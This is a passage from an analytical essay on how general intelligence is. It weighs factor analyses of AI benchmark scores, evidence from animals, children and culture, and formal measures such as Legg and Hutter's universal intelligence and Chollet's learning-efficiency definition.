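Part of the difference arises because the AI tests are more precise. People get tired, so their tests have to be short, and luck affects short tests more. Psychologists measure a test's precision by its reliability, where 1 means luck doesn't affect the scores. The AI tests had a median reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for the parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Dividing each average correlation by the typical reliability roughly corrects for imprecision. The human average rises to about 0.61 and the AI average to about 0.75, so precision explains a little under half the gap.

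The AI tests were also more alike. They were all verbal, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But even the verbal parts of the adult intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

The researchers expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but that structure didn't fit the data. They settled on a general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and had to allow extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. The evidence for a general factor is therefore much better than the evidence for a human-like hierarchy.

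Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. Gignac had argued elsewhere that language models may show achievement (doing well on material they were trained on) rather than an ability to solve new problems. Krakauer reports achievement as the study's conclusion, but Ilić and Gignac wrote that the matter "remains to be determined". Correlations alone can't determine it, because exam results would also correlate strongly in a class where some pupils had crammed for every exam and others for none.

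### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer examined whether the general factor changes as the technology does. He collected scores for 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, and among those the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks: MMLU, school mathematics problems, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

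| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Krakauer suggests that until then, developers had all been making their models larger and training them on more data, so the models improved at everything together, and that developers then began to specialise.

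The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this, because the last period contains only four models. With so few, some benchmarks correlate by chance, and four unrelated benchmarks would still give a first component of roughly 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the result statistically. His comparison of the two middle periods is better evidence. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%, and both figures are well above what chance would produce. The size of the fall is still uncertain, because seven models is a small sample.

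Even a real fall in the share of variance explained by the first component would not mean that models had become narrower. If every model improved at everything, but some improved most at mathematics and others at programming, the share would fall because the models would differ in more ways.

Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against each other beneath the general factor, because seven of the ten correlations between five benchmarks were negative once he removed the first component. But the arithmetic almost guarantees this. The five benchmarks contributed nearly equally to the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative.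 Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science questions, and school mathematics with programming, which suggests some grouping of abilities.

### One factor or several

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used more recent and more complete scores, from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The 12 benchmarks included academic questions, scientific programming and four tests of professional or multi-step work, such as banking tasks. Ninety-six configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, had scores on all 12. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

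Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. In this method, the researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than nearly all of its random counterparts. Zhu's first component accounted for as much variance as 9.53 benchmarks, compared with a chance level of 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, which was below its chance level of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

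A second test gave a different result. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven, using either their simple average or three factors. For the four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, the average predicted 77% of the variance and the three factors predicted 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it also appeared on seven of the other eight benchmarks. It held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

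These results are compatible. One factor captures most of the differences between the models. The rest contains some useful information, but too little to stand out as a second factor in a sample of 96. Somebody choosing a model for office work might care about those last few percentage points, even though they hardly change the overall pattern.

Other researchers have reported different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu cites a study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors among 29 models, and one by Maimon and colleagues that found eight among 60.

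Some of this disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any component that accounts for more variance than a single test, together with a threshold for the total variance explained. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many components when there are many tests and few test-takers. With 60 models and 44 benchmarks, as in their study, more than a dozen components would pass it even if the scores were random.

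Sample size matters under parallel analysis too, because chance produces smaller components in larger samples, so smaller real factors can pass the test. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, and parallel analysis supported five factors. The first was still dominant, with 72% of the variance the tests shared. When Kearns assumed that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, two large factors replaced it, with about 41% and 37%. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment made the first factor more dominant. The number of large factors therefore depends partly on how scores are assumed to rise with ability, and nobody has a strong independent reason to choose one shape over another.

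The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, especially when some are saturated, meaning the best models score close to full marks. If every model in a sample scores between 95% and 98%, the remaining differences may be mostly luck or mistakes in the answer key, and the benchmark will correlate weakly with the others. Benchmarks so hard that every model scores near zero have the same problem. Zhu cites a study in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated. Saturation may also have contributed to Krakauer's 64%, since his four benchmarks were older and the models in his last period were the strongest.

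### Release dates and model size

A sample of models released over several years can show a strong general factor simply because average scores on different benchmarks rise over time. Suppose that two benchmarks are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, and that scores on each typically vary by about 10 points around that year's average. Developers improve both abilities, so the average on each benchmark rises from 20 to 50 to 80 over three years. Across all the models from those three years, the two benchmarks correlate at about 0.86.

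The same thing would happen if a psychologist tested children aged five to fifteen together. The older children would do better at nearly everything, which is why psychologists usually compare people of the same age. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Two models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

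Researchers can remove the trend by measuring how far each model's scores are above or below those expected for its release date. When Krakauer did this for his 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's sample, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor, and removing the trend lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's data are consistent with anything from no fall to one of more than 30 percentage points. In both studies, parallel analysis still supported one factor afterwards.

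Kearns instead adjusted for model size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values set during training. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which happens to be close to the human figure. So the general factor partly measures how large or recent a model is, but size and recency don't explain all of it.

Some of what these adjustments remove is real improvement, since newer models are better at both mathematics and programming. The adjustments are useful for finding out whether, among models of the same age or size, those that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at programming.

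### Why AI models are unusual test-takers

Psychologists can usually treat the people in a sample as independent, but AI models are much less so. Developers train them on overlapping internet text, using similar methods, and often make a new model by adjusting an existing one. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their models partly for this reason, but the remaining 591 still have far more in common than a group of strangers does.

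Developers also know the tests and which ones buyers and journalists pay attention to, so they can train the next model to do better on those. This goes further than a student revising for an exam, because nobody designs the next generation of students to pass it.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and have to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, because models that did well on one task would tend to do well on others.

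Epoch's own analysis contains some evidence for the contingent world. The first component accounted for only about half of the variance, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied, including vision, games and computer use. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work, and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch treats this as only slight evidence, which seems right for a borderline component.

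A better test would be a new benchmark of an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If scores on it correlated strongly with the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers have put in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

Researchers can already partly explain the general factor in AI, whereas psychologists have not found the cause of *g* in people. Model size alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor and nearly half in Kearns's first factor. Developers can also run experiments that psychologists can't, such as training two models that differ only in size or only in their data and seeing which scores change.

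### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the idea of a single factor by giving each model one number. Epoch wanted a scale that would outlast individual benchmarks, since a test that was hard for 2023 models may be useless for 2026 models. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks by using models that took more than one of them. Similarly, examiners could compare two year groups that sat different exams if some students had sat both.

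The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, without using release dates or model sizes. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's exact capability.

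To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that Celsius assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water, so GPT-5's higher number doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. The scale is meaningful because it predicts test scores. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. Between 130 and 150 on the scale, a model's score should rise from about 4% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 23% to 59% on WeirdML.

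The formula gives each model only one value of C, so it assumes that a model with a higher value should do better on every benchmark, and it treats any exception as noise. Real models don't follow this rule exactly. For example, the Claude models that stood out in Epoch's analysis were better at long tasks and worse at advanced mathematics than you would expect from a single number. A single number also couldn't accurately describe a person who beat a model at visual puzzles but lost to it on graduate-level science.

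The assumption is fairly good as a summary. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings, and Zhu's simple average predicted most of the variation in benchmarks it did not include. The index works well for describing how quickly AI is improving overall. It is less useful for choosing between two models with similar scores, especially since Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise.

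### A positive manifold without human minds

Language models have no genes, childhoods or schooling, but their test scores still show a positive manifold. The positive manifold that psychologists find in human scores is therefore not unique to humans.

AI models learned a great deal of knowledge from human writing, but they probably did not inherit the positive manifold from people. The positive manifold concerns differences between test-takers, and one model does better than another mostly because of its size, its training data and the methods available when its developers built it. None of these is a copy of what makes one person better than another at tests.

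The AI results also don't establish what causes *g* in people, because similar correlations can have different causes. They show that a strong general factor can arise when some test-takers have more resources than others. Better health and schooling might contribute to the human factor in a similar way, but psychologists would need evidence from people to find out how much.

Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed defining artificial general intelligence by the positive manifold instead of by human-level ability. This would match how psychologists use "general intelligence", but the term would no longer describe how much a single machine can do, which is what most people want to know about AI.

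## Evidence from evolution, other animals and culture

A general factor describes how test-takers differ. It doesn't explain why almost any healthy child can learn to herd goats, read music or drive a lorry. Some psychologists think people are so versatile because the human mind contains many mechanisms, each evolved to solve a particular problem. Others think human ancestors evolved an unusually powerful ability to learn and reason about anything. Anthropologists add that people learn much of what they can do from other people.

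### A mind made of specialists

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, think the mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, they argue that natural selection can produce mechanisms only for problems that arose again and again in our ancestors' lives and affected how many children they had, such as choosing food or finding a mate. One mechanism rarely does two such jobs well. A woman who chose a husband by the standards she applied to food, for example, would probably choose badly.

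Cosmides and Tooby say that each mechanism comes with a "crib sheet", a set of built-in assumptions about its subject. Babies less than ten minutes old turn towards patterns that look like faces, but not towards scrambled versions of them. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a learner without such assumptions would have too many possibilities to consider. The no-free-lunch theorem partly supports them, since every learner needs some assumptions, but it doesn't imply that each subject needs its own set.

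Cosmides and Tooby take their explanation of human versatility from the psychologist William James, who suggested in 1890 that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts. Their paper *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence* compares the mind to a computer that comes with many separate programs, and argues that people can combine these programs in powerful ways. On this view, newer skills are by-products. People can surf, for example, because their ancestors evolved good balance for walking on two legs. This is convincing for surfing, but explaining calculus in the same way would require identifying the older mechanisms that it uses.

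Their best-known evidence is a puzzle with four cards. Each card describes a resident of Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a destination on one side and a means of transport on the other. The visible sides read "Boston", "Arlington", "subway" and "cab". People are asked to turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation of the rule that anyone who goes to Boston takes the subway. Fewer than 25% correctly choose "Boston" and "cab". But 65 to 80% succeed at a version with the same logic, in which they have to catch cheats who break the rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo.

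The results show that people don't apply one logical procedure equally well to every subject. They are weaker evidence that a mechanism for catching cheats evolved, because all children grow up with rules about who may have what, and could learn to look for cheats. Cosmides and Tooby reply that the effect disappears when violations would be innocent mistakes. However, children could learn that distinction from experience too.

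The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a narrower version of modularity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out. For Fodor, the most important feature of a mental module is that it can't use knowledge from elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this way, but reasoning and planning were not. A juror judging an alibi, for example, can draw on anything she knows, including bus timetables and the weather.

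Even the illusion depends partly on upbringing. Western adults are more susceptible than adults elsewhere, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune. Fodor's defenders can accept this, because a module could develop differently in different surroundings.

Neither version of modularity implies that people can solve only a narrow range of problems. A mind made of specialised mechanisms could still be general, just as a hospital staffed entirely by specialists can treat nearly every disease. Modularity is a claim about how the mind works, and it affects how general people are mainly when they meet a problem that none of their specialised mechanisms fits.

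### The case for a general ability

Natural selection can't produce a specialised mechanism for a problem that no ancestor faced. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* argues from this that some abilities are general. Repeated winters can favour birds with a good memory for where they stored food, but an animal that finds a new way to get food has solved a problem its species may never have faced.

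A general ability also has disadvantages. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, point out that it seems to need a lot of extra brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and that an animal has to spend time learning before it benefits. The animal also has to work out what to pay attention to. They suggest that young animals do this partly by following their mothers and copying other adults. Those adults have survived, so what they do is usually worth learning.

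Burkart and colleagues also point out that learned skills can become automatic, which weakens the common argument that fast, automatic mental processes are evidence of evolved modules. A fluent reader can hardly look at a word without reading it, although writing is far too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading.

### General factors in other species

If a general ability evolved, other animals might have some of it. The best evidence comes from laboratory mice. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes an experiment in which 56 genetically varied mice did five learning tasks, including telling odours apart and finding their way around. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 38% of the differences in their performance. In most later studies of mice, the figure was between 30 and 40%, according to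 Burkart and colleagues, although one study of 60 mice found no general factor.

Mice given a drug that reduces anxiety explored more but did no better on the tasks, which suggests that differences in fearfulness don't explain the differences in their scores. Training the mice's working memory did improve their general scores.

*A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports a factor that explained 41 to 42% of the variance in two groups of 30 mice, and calls this very similar to the human figure. The similarity is misleading because using only five tests inflates the first factor's share. With five tests, an average correlation of about 0.27 is enough to produce a share of 42%, and human tests typically correlate much more strongly. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, combined 555 correlations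 from animal studies and found an average of only 0.19. Animals do seem to have a weak positive manifold.

Correlations between tasks may be weaker still in the wild. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* found none that were significant. A possible reason, according to Burkart and colleagues, is that laboratory animals lead nearly identical lives, whereas wild animals have different experiences and so become good at different things.

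Researchers can also compare whole species. Burkart and colleagues describe a study that used published reports to compare 62 primate species on five kinds of behaviour, including tool use, deception and finding new solutions to problems. One factor explained 65% of the differences between species, and species with larger brains scored higher. If each species had evolved its own set of unrelated mechanisms, the same species would be unlikely to do well on all five. However, *A Modular Mind* tested 99 individual animals from seven primate species and found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues think these species were too similar and the individual scores too noisy to reveal one, which is plausible but untested.

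Several researchers replying to Burkart and colleagues object to inferring a general ability from a general factor. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Overlapping mechanisms could produce the same correlations, as they could in human scores.

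Burkart and colleagues had anticipated some of this and listed tests that would help. One would check whether animals with high general scores are better at applying a solution from one kind of problem to another, which is close to what most people mean by generality. At the time, nobody had tested this in rodents or primates.

### Young children compared with apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children should have been ahead by about the same amount on every kind of task if people simply have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on social tasks if people evolved special skills for learning from others.

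| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tracking a hidden reward as it changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

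The overall scores fit the second prediction well. But the size of the social gap depends heavily on copying, which Herrmann and colleagues tested with only three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better on physical tasks that involved hidden causes, such as locating a reward by the noise it makes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

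The equal scores on physical tasks also depend on the ages compared. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and ten-year-old children would have done much better than toddlers. The cultural explanation predicts this too, since older children have had longer to learn from others. The experiment therefore can't show how much of children's later improvement comes from teaching and how much from brain growth.

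Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the researchers found no general factor in the scores, and conclude that the difference between people and apes is not just a matter of "more cerebral horsepower". The lack of a general factor is weak support for this conclusion. The children's scores showed no general factor either, although psychologists routinely find one in people, so the tests may have been poor at detecting it. A later study of 99 chimpanzees, using 13 of the tasks with some changes, found one. People could also differ from apes in general ability even if neither had a general factor.

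### What other animals do better

Adults would easily beat chimpanzees at reaching a reward with a stick, but they never catch up with other animals at some things. Birds that store food for the winter remember exceptionally well where they put it, and homing pigeons are remarkable navigators. Cosmides and Tooby point out that people can't learn to echolocate as well as bats, despite having far larger brains, because they lack the right circuits. Some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, but with far less precision than bats.

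So a large brain and plenty of practice don't make up for every missing specialisation. People have mostly overcome such limits with instruments like sonar and satellite navigation.

### Moravec's paradox

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that this is because animals have been evolving ways to sense and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. So, as Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, walking feels easy only because people evolved to be good at it.

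Cosmides and Tooby make the same point about vision. A child who sees her mother walk across a room feels no effort, but her brain has to work out shape, motion, distance and colour, and then recognise the face. Picking up a glass also feels easy, but according to an interview in The Robot Report, a robot has to judge exactly where the glass is, move its fingertips there and close them in the right way.

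If Moravec was right, people are worst at judging the difficulty of what they do best. Someone who carries a tray through a crowded café uses old, highly specialised abilities and hardly notices. Mathematics seems much harder, but that may only be because the human brain is poorly suited to it. This supports LeCun's view that people overestimate how general their intelligence is.

Recent results partly fit the paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, noted that language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't write down the answers with a pencil. In March 2026 two roboticists said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* that humanoid robots still couldn't handle stairs and doors reliably. But robots are improving quickly, which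 Quanta attributes to better machine vision, nimbler electric motors and, most recently, methods adapted from chatbots. In February, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed a martial arts routine in Beijing. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* describes the performance as fluid and perfectly synchronised. A routine is easier than housework in one respect, because the robots' makers know every movement in advance.

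Experts disagree about how long the rest will take. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few" years from being solved. Six months later the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

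Language fits Moravec's paradox badly. Children learn to talk without lessons, and adults follow a conversation with little effort, so by Moravec's reasoning language should have been among the last things machines mastered. Instead, chatbots became fluent before robots could reliably open doors. Computers can also now recognise a cat in a photograph, another skill that people find effortless. A different explanation for why machines learned these skills first is that developers had billions of pages of text and pictures to train on, but no comparable record of what people feel in their hands when they turn a key. If that is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly as companies collect more recordings, however long ago the human skill evolved.

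### How much people owe to each other

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate cakes made from nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers made their own without knowing all the steps. They grew weaker despite eating plenty of it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

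The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells this story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that individual intelligence is less useful than people think. Burke and Wills were capable adults, but they couldn't work out in time what the local people had learned from their elders. Henrich thinks human abilities come mainly from knowledge that accumulates over generations, often without anyone understanding why a technique works.

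Henrich illustrates the importance of learning from others with two imaginary groups. Each member of the first, the Geniuses, has a 10% chance of inventing something useful in a lifetime, but only one friend to learn from. Each member of the second, the Butterflies, has a 0.1% chance but ten friends. In both groups, somebody whose friend has the invention manages to copy it half the time. If *p* is the share of people who end up with the invention in the long run, then:

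- for the Geniuses, *p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *p*/2, so *p* is about 18%;
- for the Butterflies, 1 − *p* = 0.999 × (1 − *p*/2)¹⁰, so *p* is about 99.9%.

The Butterflies are a hundred times worse at inventing but far more likely to have the invention. The example assumes they are as good at copying, which is generous, because someone who could never have invented a bow may also struggle to copy one. Still, it shows how a sociable species could end up with much better technology than a cleverer but more solitary one.

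Michael Tomasello, who worked on the ape experiment, thinks people evolved the ability and the desire to share goals and attention, which allows them to cooperate, teach and build on earlier inventions. Herrmann and colleagues predict that a child who grew up outside any human culture "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills", though nobody could ethically test this.

If this account is right, a specialised ability may make people versatile. A child who is good at learning from others can learn to make canoes, recite prayers or do algebra, depending on who those others are. Burkart and colleagues would add that copying also takes practice and general learning ability, so natural selection for social learning may have favoured general learning ability too. The evidence from apes is therefore compatible with the evidence for a general ability.

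### Whether generality belongs to a person or a society

The claim that people are general is weakest when applied to individuals without any culture. The story of Burke and Wills suggests that even educated adults can fail at basic tasks that nobody has taught them. The claim is much stronger when applied to what a newborn could learn with the right teachers. Even then, culture makes people look more general than they are, because languages, crafts and games such as chess survive only if people can learn them.

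A person with tools can do far more. Writing makes up for a poor memory, and sonar can find a shoal of fish in the dark. But tools make it harder to say whether an ability belongs to the person or the tool. Somebody who copies the moves of a chess program will beat the world champion without understanding the game. This is another reason a measure of generality has to state how much outside help it allows.

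A modern society can do far more than any one person can, such as building an airliner, but this doesn't show that each of its members has general intelligence. A leafcutter ant colony farms fungus, disposes of waste and defends a large nest, although each ant does only a few simple jobs. Individual people are more flexible than ants. A farmer's baby could grow up to be a dentist, whereas a small leafcutter worker can't become a soldier. This flexibility lets a society move people into work that didn't exist when they were born.

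## Measures of intelligence that do not start from people

School exams, IQ tests and the tasks that psychologists give to apes all reflect what some person thought was worth testing. A few researchers have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence mathematically, so that the same definition applies to a person, a crow or a chatbot. With such a definition, they might be able to work out how general human intelligence is without assuming the answer.

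### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many earlier definitions into a single idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent keeps both if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns this and changes its guess.

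V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total at 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. (For the same reason, the no-free-lunch theorem, which counts all problems equally, doesn't apply.)

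Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for preferring simple explanations.

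The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would also score very low, because it can only play chess, and chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

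Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score on their measure. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but point out that much of the brain is "quite specialised" for processing information from the human senses. They wonder whether some machine learning programs might score higher than people. Human versatility would count for less than one might expect. Any particular environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of only 2^(−1,000), so being good at law or cookery would add almost nothing to a person's score.

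Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K. Finding a program that describes an environment shows that K is no larger than that program's length. Showing that K is no smaller would require ruling out every shorter program. However long those programs run, some will not have finished, and, as Turing proved, no general method can tell which of them eventually will. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a computer could get ever closer to the right score, with no way to tell how close it was.

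A practical test would therefore have to use a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter suggest generating programs at random, testing the agent on each, and replacing K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run.

Goldfeder and colleagues extend their argument against being good at everything computable to this definition, which they dismiss as "not feasible". This is a good objection to making a perfect score the goal of AI research, but it doesn't count against the measure. A stopwatch is useful even though no runner will ever cover 100 metres in zero seconds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related point that the score is continuous and can in principle keep rising with more computing power and data.

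### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on which universal machine runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent 1 scores 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while agent 2 scores 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B.

| Shortest programs | Weight of A | Weight of B | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
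|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits for A, 5 bits for B | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.231 | 0.100 |
| 5 bits for A, 2 bits for B | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.078 | 0.209 |

Agent 1 is more than twice as intelligent as agent 2 on the first machine and less than half as intelligent on the second, although neither agent's behavior changes.

The fixed length of a translating program still limits how much K can change. But even a limited change can have a large effect, because the shortest programs have the largest weights, and each bit added to a program's length halves its weight. A difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

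In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how serious the problem is. They consider every weighting that a suitable reference machine could produce, as long as each computable environment gets some weight. One such weighting puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment in which only the first move matters, because one move brings full reward forever and the other brings none. An agent's score is then either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever it does in all the other environments.

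"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any behaviour a computer could produce, including doing nothing, some weighting of environments gives that behaviour almost the highest possible score. Such a weighting puts a lot of weight on an environment that permanently withholds all reward after any departure from the behaviour. The weighting depends on the choice of reference machine, the computer model used to measure how simple each environment is. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a given weighting, can score close to the lowest possible if it is defined with one reference machine and tested with another.

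The obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Legg and Hutter had proposed using only simple machines, and they expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agreed that their machines were unnatural but had no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller had tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution.

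Another possibility is to accept only machines that are easy to translate into and out of some standard machine. But somebody has to choose the standard machine, and the rule might not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a rigged machine may need only 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. Translating in the other direction mostly requires describing the ordinary machine and the favoured behaviour, and a behaviour such as "do nothing" can be described very briefly.

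These results rule out an absolute score, but some comparisons are still useful. With almost any ordinary programming language, an agent that learns would probably score higher than one that presses buttons at random. The scores of a person and a good AI model could be much closer, so the choice of language might decide which scores higher.

Some critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, Legg and Hutter would need another reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

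### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a machine's skill is a poor guide to its intelligence because engineers can produce skill by writing the solution into a program, as they largely did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enough training data. Given enough recorded examples, a program that looks up the most similar situation it has seen could master any video game. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been good at learning, but we can't infer the same about a machine.

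Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet's measure of intelligence is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill, averaged over a stated range of tasks that he calls the scope. Prior knowledge is the share of a task's shortest solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant information it receives in training that is new to it.

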